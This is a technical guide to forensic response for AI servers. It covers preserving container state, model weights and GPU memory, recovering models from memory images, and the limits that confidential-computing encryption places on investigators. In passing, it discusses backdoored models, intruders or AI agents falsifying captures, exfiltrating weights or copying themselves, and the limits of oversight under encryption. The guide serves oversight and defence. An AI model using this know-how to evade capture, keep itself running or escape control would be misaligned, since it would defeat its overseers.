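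The checkpoint commands in CRIU, Docker and Podman stop processes by default after saving them. Responders should add the "leave running" option to avoid losing anything that CRIU didn't save. They should also move the checkpoint archive off the node promptly, because it may contain passwords and keys in readable form.

A checkpoint leaves out kernel memory, other containers and the remains of programs that have exited. CRIU also can't save GPU memory without extra software. It fails on a process that another program is already debugging, and some malware debugs itself to block such tools. Analysts can search the saved memory for text, such as an agent's instructions, but Volatility needs a full memory capture.

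Responders should take the checkpoint first, since it is quick, and then capture the machine's full memory. The full capture matters most if an intruder may have broken out of the container, because the checkpoint won't show anything the intruder ran elsewhere on the machine.

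## Preserving model weights and GPU memory

A main memory capture usually misses most of a running AI model, because the weights in use are in GPU memory. Investigators want the weights so they can identify the model, test whether it repeats the behavior that caused the incident, and find out whether someone altered it.

Without the weights, investigators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs (black-box testing). With the weights, they can also examine the calculations in between (white-box testing). According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the same incident can support different conclusions depending on investigators' access to the model.

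Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, compared black-box and white-box tests on models that recognize traffic signs. They planted backdoors that could make a model report a speed limit when a sign had a particular mark. The black-box test ran for 41 to 58 hours on each poisoned model and missed every backdoor. The white-box test found all of them in about an hour and a half each, with four false alarms. These were small image models, and investigators can't count on such a clear result with a large language model.

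To test whether a model repeats its behavior, investigators also need the instructions, tools and settings it had at the time. Even with these, a language model's replies vary because the software running it usually picks each word partly at random. One run without the behavior therefore proves little, and investigators may need hundreds of runs.

### When responders can skip the copy

Many organizations run models that anyone can download. If the hash of every weight file matches the published one, responders can record the hashes and the exact version and fetch the files again later. They should keep a copy anyway if the publisher might withdraw the model.

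Responders should calculate the hashes from a disk snapshot where they can, because an intruder who controls the kernel could feed false data to a hashing program inside the guest. If the files are on a local disk, responders should copy them out and hash the copies, though a rootkit could also interfere with the copying.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because converting a model to another file format or storing each weight in fewer bits also changes the hash. When the hashes differ, investigators have to compare the weights themselves with those of the published model.

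A match verifies only the file, and the model running on the server may differ from it. The operator may have loaded an adapter, a small add-on file that changes the model's behavior. A program can also change the weights after loading them. Responders should check which files the serving program (the software that runs the model and answers requests) has open and what command started it. If they suspect that the weights were changed in memory, they should capture GPU memory even though the file matches.

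### Where the weights are

A serving program typically gets the weights from remote storage, saves them on a disk, reads them into main memory and copies them to the GPU. This can be slow. Finn, in *Cloudburst*, timed a server that took 695 seconds to start a model with 122 billion parameters, and loading the weights took 531 of them. Each stage can leave a copy behind:

| Place | What responders may find there | How they can copy it |
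|---|---|---|
| Remote storage | The original files and earlier versions | Through the control plane |
| Network-attached disk | The downloaded files | With a snapshot |
| Local disk | The downloaded files | From inside the guest |
| Main memory | Part or all of the files, in the disk cache | With a main memory capture |
| GPU memory | The weights in use | With the GPU tools described below |

Responders should look for the model files first, since files are much easier to copy than GPU memory. But the files may be unreadable, missing or out of date. Oygenblik and colleagues point out that a stored model may be encrypted, or that a program may load it over a network from another country, where investigators have no authority. If a program decrypts the weights as it loads them, the disk holds only the encrypted version, but *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) notes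 that the weights are readable in memory once loaded.

Training can also make the copy on disk out of date. Some systems keep adjusting a model while people use it, and some training systems send updated weights straight to the serving machines without saving a file each time. If the last save was at 13:00 and the incident happened at 14:00, the weights in use during the incident may exist only in GPU memory.

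An intruder might load a model and then delete its files. On Linux, a deleted file stays on the disk while a program has it open, and responders can copy it through that program's entry in `/proc`. They should try this before the program stops.

### How much there is to copy

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bytes per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte each or 2 TB at two bytes each, both of which are common choices.

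Training needs much more space because the training program keeps extra numbers for each parameter to calculate the next adjustment. A saved training state, or checkpoint, takes about 16 GB per billion parameters, according to *GoCkpt* (2025), so a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 TB. Investigators who only want to run the model don't need to save the extra numbers.

These are the shortest times for writing each amount to one of AWS's standard gp3 disks:

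| What responders copy | Size | Default disk speed (125 MiB/s) | Maximum disk speed (2,000 MiB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model at one byte each | 1 TB | 2.1 hours | 8 minutes |
| All the memory of eight 192 GB GPUs | 1.5 TB | 3.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Full training checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model | 16 TB | 34 hours | 2.1 hours |

### When one instance holds only a fragment

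Large models don't fit on one GPU. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with about 72 billion parameters, needs more memory than an Nvidia H100 has, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Its weights alone take up 144 GB at two bytes each, and the common version of the H100 has 80 GB. Operators therefore split a large model across several GPUs, giving each either a slice of every layer or some of the layers.

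A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs at least two of these servers. If responders capture the memory of only one of the two, they get about half of the weights and can't run the model. A server with eight newer GPUs of 192 GB each could hold the whole model.

Small models can also be split across GPUs, especially during training. *LayerCheck* (2026) trained models with as few as one billion parameters and split each one, along with the extra values that training needs, among eight GPUs. Saved checkpoints are often split the same way, and each process reads back its own files when the job restarts, as *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes. Losing one process's files can therefore leave the model incomplete.

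Responders should find every server in the group before they copy anything, and record which process held which part of the model. The start-up commands usually contain this information. A large service may run several identical copies of the model, so an operator might be able to replace a lost part with the matching part from another group of servers, but only if nobody altered the suspect copy.

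### What else GPU memory holds

Apart from the weights, the largest item in a serving machine's GPU memory is usually the attention cache, or KV cache. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates numbers that it needs to process later tokens. The serving program stores these numbers in the cache so the GPU doesn't have to recalculate them.

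The cache is evidence of the requests the model was working on, but investigators can't read it as text. The requests are easier to find in main memory, where the serving program normally keeps each one as text or as a list of token numbers. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) captured main memory with LiME and WinPmem during conversations with models on ordinary computers, and lists users' prompts among the items that may never reach the disk. Investigators who have the weights and a suspected prompt could in principle run the prompt and compare the resulting cache with the captured one.

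Isolation also affects the cache, because many serving programs cancel a request when the user's connection drops and mark its part of the cache as free. The old values usually stay in place until another request overwrites them, and an isolated server receives no new requests. But the program may delete its record of which part belonged to which user. Responders who need that record should capture main memory soon after isolation, or just before it if they can accept the risk.

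The weights are less urgent to copy because they don't change while a model is only answering requests. *Concordia* (2026) tracked changes in GPU memory while a small model ran. The first check found 20 MB of changes, all in the attention cache, and the later checks found none. A slow copy of the weights should therefore avoid the inconsistencies that affect main memory captures. This doesn't apply during training, which changes the weights at every step.

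### Moving GPU memory into main memory

LiME and similar tools read only the addresses that the kernel lists as main memory. GPU memory is normally on a separate device with its own addresses, and a program must use the GPU's driver to copy it.

The easiest method is to use the suspect program's own save function, if it has one. Training programs usually do, because they save their progress regularly. This method captures the weights but not the requests in progress, and an intruder who controls the program could make it save something else.

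Some serving programs also have a sleep function that frees the GPU for other work. vLLM, a widely used serving program, has two sleep levels. The lighter level moves the weights to main memory and discards the attention cache. The deeper level discards both, so a responder who chooses it by mistake destroys the weights.

Nvidia's cuda-checkpoint tool doesn't depend on a save function. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes how the tool suspends a program:

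1. It blocks new GPU work from the program.
2. It waits for work already in progress to finish.
3. The driver copies the program's GPU memory into main memory.
4. The driver releases the GPU.

The weights are then in main memory, where ordinary tools can copy them. In *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* (2026), Finn demonstrated this with a program that kept a counter in GPU memory. He suspended the program, found the counter in main memory and changed it to 424,242. When he resumed the program and sent it a message, it replied with 424,243.

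Anyone with administrator rights could alter captured weights in the same way, so responders should copy and hash them promptly. Finn also found that a thread inside the suspended program does the copying. An intruder who controls that program may be able to block or falsify the copy, just as a rootkit can interfere with a main memory capture.

cuda-checkpoint suspends GPU work but leaves the program's CPU threads running, so the program can mistake the suspension for a failure and restart the work, destroying the evidence. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models, which detects unresponsive GPU tasks and restarts them.

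Their tool, CRIUgpu, avoids this by pausing the processor threads before it copies GPU memory. It then saves main memory and GPU memory together, so the two match. The developers added it to CRIU, the tool for checkpointing containers, in version 4.0. If the GPU doesn't finish its work within ten seconds, CRIUgpu stops the attempt by default and tries to return the program to its original state. It also works with AMD GPUs, where the driver lets CRIUgpu write GPU memory to files without first moving it into main memory.

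### What the Nvidia tools require

To copy GPU memory, the suspect machine must run Linux and version 550 or later of NVIDIA's driver. Responders need administrator rights and, on Kubernetes, a container with broad access to its host. *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes a system of this kind that NVIDIA has built but still labels experimental. Responders should check whether the GPU is in an encrypted mode, which may prevent a copy.

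cuda-checkpoint also needs enough free main memory to hold the copy, which is about 1.5 TB for a program that uses all of the memory on eight 192 GB GPUs. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* describes a newer option that lets a separate program copy GPU memory directly to storage, but somebody has to write that program before an incident.

The most serious limitation affects the largest models. *Foundry* (2026) reports that Nvidia's driver can't checkpoint memory that separate processes share directly, so operators can't simply apply the driver's checkpointing to a model running across several GPUs. Stoyanov and colleagues saved programs on up to four GPUs in one server, but those tests put a full copy of a small model on each GPU. In 2025, cuda-checkpoint didn't support NCCL, the Nvidia library that GPUs commonly use to exchange data, although Nvidia expected to add support.

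A team should therefore test the tool on its own model, driver and GPU type. One user's post on Nvidia's support forum, *Running cuda-checkpoint on SGLang fails on H200, but succeeds on H100*, describes different results on two closely related GPUs. A failed attempt on the real machine could leave the program broken, since the tool's first version wasn't designed to keep a program working after an error.

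### How long the capture takes

Stoyanov and colleagues used CRIUgpu to save a training program for Llama 3.1 8B that used 54 GB of GPU memory. The checkpoint took 77 seconds on an H100, including 47 seconds to write the data to storage. On an older A100, it took 146 seconds, though that server also had less main memory and fewer processor cores.

In the four-GPU test, a 41 GB checkpoint took 55 seconds, and a 10 GB checkpoint on one GPU took 13 seconds. At that rate, about 0.75 GB per second, a checkpoint of eight full 192 GB GPUs would take around 34 minutes. Faster storage should shorten this, but the estimate needs to be tested before anyone plans around it.

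Copying GPU memory into main memory is only part of preserving it, and the copying can be made faster. Finn measured about 3 GiB per second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with most of the time spent preparing main memory to receive the data. Turning on a Linux setting that manages memory in larger blocks cut a full suspend-and-resume cycle for about 8.4 GiB from 3.9 seconds to 1.6.

NVIDIA (2026) reports a much shorter time, under five seconds, for starting a 120-billion-parameter model from a snapshot, but that is the time to restore a prepared snapshot. Nvidia's system also drops the attention cache to keep snapshots small, which reduced the snapshot of one 0.6-billion-parameter model from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB. Investigators who want to preserve the requests in progress should leave that option off.

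### Which memory to capture first

GPU memory normally survives as long as the program keeps running, so responders should usually capture main memory first. Moving hundreds of gigabytes out of the GPU first would overwrite evidence in free main memory. But if the program looks likely to crash or exit, responders should save the GPU memory immediately. With an ordinary container, by contrast, the quick checkpoint comes before the main memory capture.

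When a model runs across several servers, suspending one can make the program exit on the others, as can cutting the links between them. The team should suspend all the servers as close to simultaneously as it can. It should also copy any weight files from local disks before it tries the GPU tools, so that less is lost if those tools fail.

### Recovering a model from memory images

A copy of GPU memory contains long runs of numbers with no labels to show where one layer of the model ends and the next begins, so it isn't immediately usable as a model. The labels are in main memory, which is another reason to capture both.

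*AI Psychiatry* was an early demonstration that investigators can put the two back together. Oygenblik and colleagues captured main memory with LiME and then immediately captured GPU memory with Nvidia's debugger, CUDA-GDB. The debugger stops the program and writes its GPU memory to a file through a channel that CUDA creates when the program starts. Their own tool, AiP, then rebuilt the model:

1. AiP finds the program in the main memory image and searches its list of Python objects for the model.
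2. It reads the name and shape of each layer, which determine how many weights the layer should have.
3. It follows the addresses stored in main memory to the matching numbers in the GPU image, and rejects candidates that are the wrong size or that the program had already discarded.
4. It loads the recovered weights into a new copy of the model on the investigator's machine.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of five model designs and six software versions. Four designs classified images, and the fifth judged whether film reviews were positive. AiP recovered every layer and weight in all 30 cases, and each rebuilt model was as accurate as the original. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence of an exact copy than identical answers to every input, because two slightly different models can be equally accurate.

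AiP also rebuilt models that were still being trained. The researchers captured each of two models ten times, at five-minute intervals, and added poisoned training data partway through. The backdoor appeared in the rebuilt models at the same point as in the originals. In a real case, a similar series of captures could help investigators date an alteration.

Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours, and the software made a large difference. Every model built with PyTorch, the usual choice for large language models, took less than 11 minutes.

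The largest model tested had about 95 million parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card. A trillion-parameter model is more than 10,000 times larger and would be split across several GPUs. The researchers argue that their method scales well because recovery time didn't depend closely on model size, but they tested only small models over a 35-fold size range, which is weak evidence for that. AiP also needs complete memory images and a standard software framework.

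An operator may have written custom code for some of a model's layers, and the weights won't run without it. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik's group presented a new tool, Zen, that also recovers this code from main memory and compares the model with a library of known ones. In an example involving a drone, Zen found 59,054 functions in memory, narrowed them to 342 that belonged to the model, and identified the model as a modified version of YoloV5, a public image model.

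Zen matched all 21 models in the main test to the correct originals. The models were customized by up to 83.3% and included versions of Llama 3 and other recent models. Zen is most useful when an operator has modified a public model and hidden its origin, because the altered files wouldn't match any published hash. It can't identify a model if the original isn't in its library, and it assumes that the hardware doesn't encrypt memory.

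Operators may also start to hide weights from tools like these. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that PyTorch stores data in GPU memory in predictable patterns, which could help a thief find the weights. It proposes scrambling the layout as a defense, which could also slow an investigator.

### Storing captured weights safely

Anyone who steals a preserved copy of dangerous weights can run the model on rented GPUs without the original operator's limits or monitoring, and no one can recall the copy. Even a 70-billion-parameter model, at 140 GB, fits on a cheap portable drive.

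The team should store the weights separately from the other case files and encrypt them with a key used for nothing else. An analyst who needs the traffic logs then has no reason to hold a key that decrypts the weights. The team should also record every read, block copying to other accounts, and require two people to approve each decryption.

The same protection has to cover every other file that contains the weights. Disk snapshots, main memory captures and GPU checkpoints can each include a complete copy, and responders may make several of each during one incident. Locking up the weight files protects very little if a disk snapshot that contains them stays in the ordinary evidence account. The inventory should note which items contain or might contain weights.

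Testing a preserved model creates another opportunity for escape. Investigators shouldn't restore a full checkpoint just to question the model, because that also restarts the agent or intruder's program that was running with it. They should load only the weights into fresh software, on a machine with no network access or credentials and only the tools the test needs.

Loading a model file can also be risky. Programs often save models with pickle, a Python format that can run commands when someone loads the file, so an intruder could hide malware in a model file. Investigators should use a loading option that accepts only weights, and convert the file to a format that can't contain code before sharing it.

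## What encrypted memory puts out of reach

Some cloud processors encrypt an instance's memory so that even the provider can't read it. A capture tool inside the guest still works, but the hypervisor can copy only ciphertext. As on AWS, the provider can still isolate or terminate the instance but needs the tenant's help to capture its memory in readable form.

### Four kinds of memory protection

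"Encrypted memory" can mean any of four arrangements, and one of them doesn't get in an investigator's way at all:

| Arrangement | Who can read the memory | Capture inside the guest | Capture from beneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole host (AMD SME) | The guest and the hypervisor | Works | Works, if the provider has a tool for it |
| Confidential virtual machine (AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX) | Software in the guest | Works, with the usual errors and risks | Yields ciphertext at best, unless the tenant allowed debugging at launch |
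| Enclave (Intel SGX) | Only the code inside the enclave | Works for everything except the enclave | Fails for the enclave |
| Confidential GPU mode (NVIDIA) | Programs in the confidential virtual machine that uses the GPU | May work through the GPU's driver | The GPU blocks it |

With host-wide encryption, the processor decrypts memory for any software that has access to it, including the hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's version, Secure Memory Encryption (SME), as protection against physical attacks, such as someone stealing a memory module, but not against software on the host. A provider that advertises encrypted memory may mean only this. (On AWS, the obstacle to capture from beneath is the design of the Nitro System, whether or not the memory is encrypted.)

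An enclave is a protected region within one program's memory. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) note in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* that developers have to split up and rewrite a program to use Intel's enclaves. These enclaves therefore suit small, critical jobs, such as handling encryption keys, better than a whole AI agent. AWS also uses the word for its Nitro Enclaves, small separate virtual machines without disks or logins. The instance that starts a Nitro Enclave can't read its memory.

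Tenants generally choose a confidential virtual machine when they create the instance, so responders can check the instance's settings in the control plane before planning a capture.

### How SEV-SNP works

SEV-SNP is AMD's current technology for confidential virtual machines. AMD designed it on the assumption that the hypervisor may be hostile. It protects an instance like this:

1. At launch, a small separate processor on the same chip, the secure processor, generates a random encryption key for the instance. Two instances started from the same image get different keys.
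2. The secure processor calculates a hash of everything the hypervisor loads into the new instance's memory. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The secure processor passes the key to the memory controller, the part of the chip that reads and writes main memory. The hypervisor can't read the key in either place.
4. While the guest runs, the memory controller encrypts its private data on the way out to main memory and decrypts it on the way back. Each request carries a number that identifies the guest, and the controller uses that number to pick the key.
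5. Whenever the guest hands control to the hypervisor, the processor encrypts the guest's registers with the same key.

Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting the guest's memory or swapping one page for another. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a Reverse Map Table, which records the guest that owns each 4 KB page of memory and the guest address it is mapped to. The processor blocks hypervisor writes to the guest's pages, and if the hypervisor puts a different page at one of those addresses, the guest gets an error the next time it reads there.

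The table also prevents a provider from inserting a capture tool into a running guest. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) lists injecting forensic code among the techniques that SEV-SNP blocks. An attempt could destroy the evidence, because a guest that follows the advice of Asad and colleagues shuts down when it detects a substituted page.

SEV-SNP also provides attestation, which lets a tenant check remotely what the machine started with. The secure processor signs a report containing a measurement of that starting state. The tenant checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one. An intruder who breaks in after the start doesn't change the measurement, so a valid report isn't evidence that the machine is clean.

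### Why the ciphertext stays unreadable

If a provider pauses a confidential instance with 64 GiB of memory and copies every page, it gets 64 GiB of ciphertext, because the memory controller doesn't apply the guest's key to requests from the hypervisor. Newer AMD chips have an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that withholds even the ciphertext.

Storing the file to decrypt later doesn't help. The key never leaves the secure processor in a form that other software can read, and *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes it as ephemeral. Once the instance has ended and its key is gone, the tenant can't decrypt the file either, even under a court order. Starting the same image again produces a new key. By contrast, the tenant or a key service normally keeps a copy of a disk's encryption key.

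Researchers have shown that attackers with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat these protections. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* places this risk outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Responders can't count on using such attacks themselves, because the attacks require special equipment and depend on the exact chip and firmware. Installing the equipment may also require switching off the host, which erases the memory.

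### How TDX differs

Intel's TDX also gives each confidential machine its own key that only the processor can access. The main difference is that AMD relies on its secure processor and the ownership table to enforce the rules, while Intel uses the TDX Module, which is software that Intel signs and the processor runs in a dedicated protected mode. The hypervisor has to go through this module to create, run or end a confidential machine.

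Intel publishes the module's source code, so outsiders can look for flaws. Cheng and colleagues point out that tenants must still trust that the version Intel signed matches the published code.

The two technologies affect a responder in the same way. Software in the guest can read the memory but the hypervisor can't, and the TDX keys that Weerasena and colleagues describe are as short-lived as AMD's.

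### What the provider can still do

Neither technology guarantees that a guest keeps running. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) states that the hypervisor can always take back control of the processor or terminate a guest without its consent. Singh's AMD slides, *SEV SNP*, likewise leave resource allocation and scheduling to the hypervisor. An AI system therefore can't use memory encryption to keep itself running. It can't use encryption to stay online either, because firewall rules and routing changes work outside the guest.

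The provider can also take disk snapshots, but these may be unreadable too. SEV-SNP protects only memory, so AMD recommends that tenants encrypt their disks from inside the guest. If they do, the provider doesn't have the key.

When a guest's memory is encrypted, the provider still has its flow logs, and the hypervisor can still observe when the guest runs, which memory pages it uses and whatever it deliberately shares, such as outgoing network packets. This information could show that a machine sent 140 GB to an unfamiliar address overnight, but not whether the data was a set of model weights if the guest encrypted it first.

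If the tenant is slow to respond, the provider's best option is usually to pause the machine. Nothing in the guest runs during the pause, and its memory stays on the host with the key still loaded. When the tenant is ready, the provider can resume the machine in isolation so that the tenant can capture its memory. The host has to stay on throughout the pause because a power failure would erase both the memory and the key.

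### Keeping the evidence obtainable

The simplest way to get the memory is for the tenant to run an ordinary capture tool in the guest. Confidential machines add two complications:

- The hypervisor may have assigned the guest some pages that the guest hasn't yet accepted. Reading one causes an error that could crash the machine, so a team should test its capture tool on a spare confidential instance.
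- The capture file loses its protection when it leaves the guest, because the guest normally exchanges data with disks and networks through unencrypted shared memory. A tenant who doesn't want the provider to read the file has to encrypt it inside the guest first.

A tenant can also build a capture agent into the machine's image and use attestation to prove that it was there at launch, provided the agent is in a part of the image that the measurement covers. Asad and colleagues explain that on a typical Linux machine, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the initial ramdisk (a small set of files used during startup), but not disks that the guest mounts later. Attestation can prove the presence of an agent on one of those disks only if the measured startup files check the disk's hash.

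A provider could use the same method to enforce a rule that high-risk machines include a capture agent. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) records the addition of a command that lets the host request a guest's attestation report, so the provider wouldn't depend on the tenant to supply one. The provider would need to know the measurement of every approved image, and changing a single byte of the measured files changes the measurement. An intruder with control of the kernel could still disable the agent after launch.

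Debugging is another option, but only if the tenant allows it before launch in the guest's policy, which limits what others can do to the guest while it runs. The hypervisor can then send the secure processor a command to decrypt parts of the guest's memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* page describes this command for the original SEV, and AMD's specification lists one for SEV-SNP. TDX has a similar debug setting.

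Nobody can switch debugging on after an incident starts. QEMU's documentation says that a hypervisor should not modify the policy, because doing so produces a bad measurement. The attestation report also shows whether debugging is on, and Asad and colleagues say that it must be off in production. Debugging makes sense on test machines, but it defeats the purpose of a confidential instance because anyone who controls the hypervisor can then read the guest's memory, much as on an ordinary instance.

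### An agent that the guest's kernel can't reach

Schwarz and Rossow's 00SEVen inspects an SEV-SNP guest without relying on its kernel, which an intruder may control. AMD's chips can divide a guest into four privilege levels. Software at the highest level can read all of the guest's memory and stop the lower levels from reading its own. 00SEVen puts a small inspection agent at the highest level and moves the operating system down one level, so a rootkit in the kernel can't read or change the agent.

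An inspection works like this:

1. The analyst connects to the agent over an encrypted connection. An attestation report tied to the connection proves that the agent is genuine, and the agent checks the analyst's certificate. The hypervisor passes the messages along but can't read them.
2. The agent asks the hypervisor to stop the operating system on all the virtual processors.
3. The agent changes a setting in each virtual processor's saved registers that makes the chip refuse to run the operating system. If the hypervisor ignored the request to stop, this change fails and the analyst notices that the inspection has stalled.
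4. The agent sends back the memory pages and registers that the analyst asks for.
5. The agent reverses the setting, and the hypervisor resumes the operating system.

Because the operating system is stopped, the pages all come from the same moment, which LiME and AVML can't achieve.

Schwarz and Rossow compared 00SEVen with KVMi, a conventional tool that inspects unencrypted guests through the hypervisor. They ran ten checks, such as listing processes and open files, 50 times each and took the median time for each check. With the analyst's software on the same server, 00SEVen's medians were on average 1.9% longer than KVMi's without an encrypted connection and 6.9% longer with one. With the software on another server on the local network, they were 20% longer, though even the slowest check had a median of only about 0.2 seconds. In a separate test, the agent found traces of all four rootkits,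 each in under 0.3 seconds.

The system reserves 256 MiB of the guest's memory by default and doesn't slow the guest when nobody is inspecting it. It can also monitor a memory page and alert the analyst when the operating system tries to change it. Intercepting each write takes about 0.75 milliseconds, compared with 0.013 with KVMi, so this monitoring suits pages that rarely change.

These figures are for short, targeted checks, and copying all of a machine's memory would take much longer. Reading one page over an encrypted connection took 0.16 milliseconds on the same server. At that rate, copying 64 GiB, or about 16.8 million pages, would take around 45 minutes. Sending many pages per request would probably shorten this, but Schwarz and Rossow designed 00SEVen to avoid full copies and didn't report a time for one.

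A tenant can't install 00SEVen on a large public cloud without the provider's help, because it needs changes to the hypervisor. The hypervisor also decides when the agent runs, so a provider working with the intruder could delay an inspection while the intruder deletes evidence. Schwarz and Rossow leave such cooperation out of their threat model, though they note that a long delay would make the analyst suspicious. Their prototype supports only Linux guests. They expect the design could be adapted to Intel's TDX, using a feature that allows up to four nested environments in one confidential machine.

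### Confidential GPUs

A confidential virtual machine doesn't protect data on an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with the H100, uses encryption and access control to extend the protection to the GPU.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts data that travels between the guest and the GPU. The GPU's driver runs in the guest and sets up encryption keys with the GPU, so the hypervisor can access only ciphertext in transit. The newer Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt traffic between GPUs.

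The H100's confidential computing mode doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory, where the model weights are. Hardware in the GPU blocks the host and other devices from reading that memory, so the provider still can't copy the weights. If the provider takes the GPU away from the guest and resets it, the reset erases the memory.

Capturing GPU memory from inside the guest may still be possible. The design doesn't obviously rule out cuda-checkpoint, because the driver that copies the memory is at one end of the encrypted link. But NVIDIA's driver may not support checkpointing in this mode, so a team should assume it fails until a test shows otherwise. The program's own save function is safer because it needs no special access to the GPU.

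Debugging is less promising. NVIDIA provides a developer mode that relaxes the protections for debugging and performance tools, but switching to it means resetting the GPU, so responders can't use it to recover a model that is already running. The recovery method in *AI Psychiatry* used NVIDIA's debugger to capture GPU memory, so it may not work on a confidential GPU.

### Should investigators have a way in?

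Schwarz and Rossow call the protection of confidential machines "a double-edged sword" because it shuts out both hostile providers and legitimate inspection services. Tenants have good reasons to want it. AMD's white paper mentions customers who want to keep their data from cloud administrators and limit their exposure to bugs in the provider's systems. Asad and colleagues write that background checks and access audits don't change what a privileged employee can technically read. The protection also makes it harder for someone at the provider to steal an AI developer's model weights.

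Giving investigators a general way to decrypt a guest's memory would weaken the protection that encryption provides. If a provider can decrypt the memory for a court, a corrupt employee or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor can use the same capability.

The case for access to encrypted memory is strongest when the tenant is the suspect. The encryption that protects a hospital's data on a confidential machine equally protects someone running stolen weights. The provider can shut the machine down, but may never learn which model it was running, what the model did or whether it copied itself elsewhere. Asking the tenant for help warns the tenant, who can then erase the evidence.

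Much of the disagreement depends on whether a tenant can give an investigator access without also giving it to the provider. Debugging gives access to anyone who controls the hypervisor, including the provider. With a privileged agent like 00SEVen's, a tenant could admit an outside investigator without admitting the provider, because the agent accepts only an analyst whose certificate the tenant approved in advance. Attestation would let others confirm that the agent was in place. However, Schwarz and Rossow built the agent for tenants inspecting their own machines, and an unwilling tenant would leave it out.

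A provider could make such an agent a condition of renting its largest GPU machines. Tenants would then have to trust the investigator to guard the certificate's private key, because anyone who stole it could read everything on those machines, including the weights. Some customers would also move to a provider without the rule.

For most instances, the tenants have the better case, because the provider can still stop a dangerous machine without being able to read its memory. The information in that memory matters more when the machine runs a highly capable model or an AI agent with broad permissions, because a copy may be running somewhere else. Operators of these systems should build in a way to capture memory and test it before launch, since nobody can add a privileged agent or allow debugging once the machine is running.

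## Choosing between faster containment and fuller evidence

If responders collect evidence before they isolate a machine, the software on it has time to copy data out or spread to other machines. If they act in haste, they may erase the machine's memory and local disks, or alert an intruder who then destroys evidence. Two formulas help a team compare these risks:

- Capture time = amount of data ÷ copying rate
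- Possible loss = outbound rate × delay before isolation

The loss formula gives an upper limit on how much bulk data, such as model weights, can be stolen. It is little help with small secrets, because an attacker can send out a password in a fraction of a second. It also doesn't cover software that spreads. If one machine is compromised and every compromised machine takes over another every ten minutes, 16 will be compromised after 40 minutes, and responders will have to quarantine all of them.

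### Why isolation conflicts less with capture than termination does

A team that terminates the instance first permanently loses the contents of main memory, GPU memory and local disks, while isolation leaves them in place. Isolation has smaller drawbacks: open connections drop, a model server may cancel requests in progress, and the suspect software may detect the change and react.

Isolating an instance can also take effect sooner than terminating it, because the instance may stay online for a minute or two while it shuts down. A team that can isolate instances reliably therefore seldom needs to terminate one to save time. Deciding whether to capture memory before or after isolation is harder.

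### The order in published procedures

AWS has published procedures that use several different orders, and AWS's blog post on automating incident response contains two of them. Its summary lists disk capture first, then isolation, then memory capture. In its detailed steps, memory capture comes before network isolation:

1. The system requests snapshots of all network-attached disks.
2. It turns on termination protection.
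3. It removes the instance's role and attaches one with minimal permissions for collecting evidence.
4. It runs the collection commands, which can include a memory capture, through Systems Manager.
5. It removes the collection role.
6. It moves the instance into a security group with no inbound or outbound rules.

The detailed order suits this design better, because a group with no rules leaves the management agent no path for receiving the capture command.

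AWS's Automated Forensics Orchestrator starts the memory capture and disk snapshots in parallel, and isolates the instance only after the memory capture. The action someone selects in Security Hub, AWS's service for collecting security alerts, determines whether it isolates the instance at all. Cianella and Fan's workflow isolates the instance before taking any snapshots. It has no memory-capture step, but it ends by creating a forensic instance that can connect to the quarantined one, so a responder could capture memory over that connection.

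| Procedure | Order |
|---|---|
| AWS blog post, summary | Disks, isolation, memory |
| AWS blog post, detailed steps | Disks, memory, isolation |
| Automated Forensics Orchestrator | Disks and memory in parallel, then isolation |
| Sample isolation workflow | Isolation, disks |

In almost every incident, a team should request the disk snapshots first and continue without waiting for the copying to finish, whether it captures memory before or after containment.

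Capturing memory before isolation records connections while they are still open, avoids alerting the intruder with a lost connection, and lets the capture tools use the existing network. On a small machine, the delay is short. At 1 GB per second, copying 16 GiB of memory takes about 17 seconds, during which a program could send at most about 21 GB at 10 gigabits per second.

Capturing memory before isolating a large AI server leaves the machine online for more than half an hour. Isolating it first limits what data can leave during that time, and the memory is still there to capture afterward.

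### How much data one eight-GPU server holds

AWS lists its P6-B200 server with 2,048 GiB of main memory, 1,432 GB of GPU memory and eight local disks of 3.84 TB each. At an assumed 1 GB per second, these are the capture times:

| What responders copy | Size | Time at 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 2.2 TB | 37 minutes |
| GPU memory | 1.43 TB | 24 minutes |
| Selected files from local disks | 2 TB | 33 minutes |
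| Everything on the local disks | 30.72 TB | 8.5 hours |

A team should replace the assumed rate with one measured on its own servers, because a slow disk can change the plan. If responders save the main memory to one gp3 disk at its default speed, the capture takes about 4.7 hours instead of 37 minutes. If the GPU capture tool moves GPU memory into main memory first, the programs on this server can be using no more than about 0.77 TB of main memory, or the copy won't fit.

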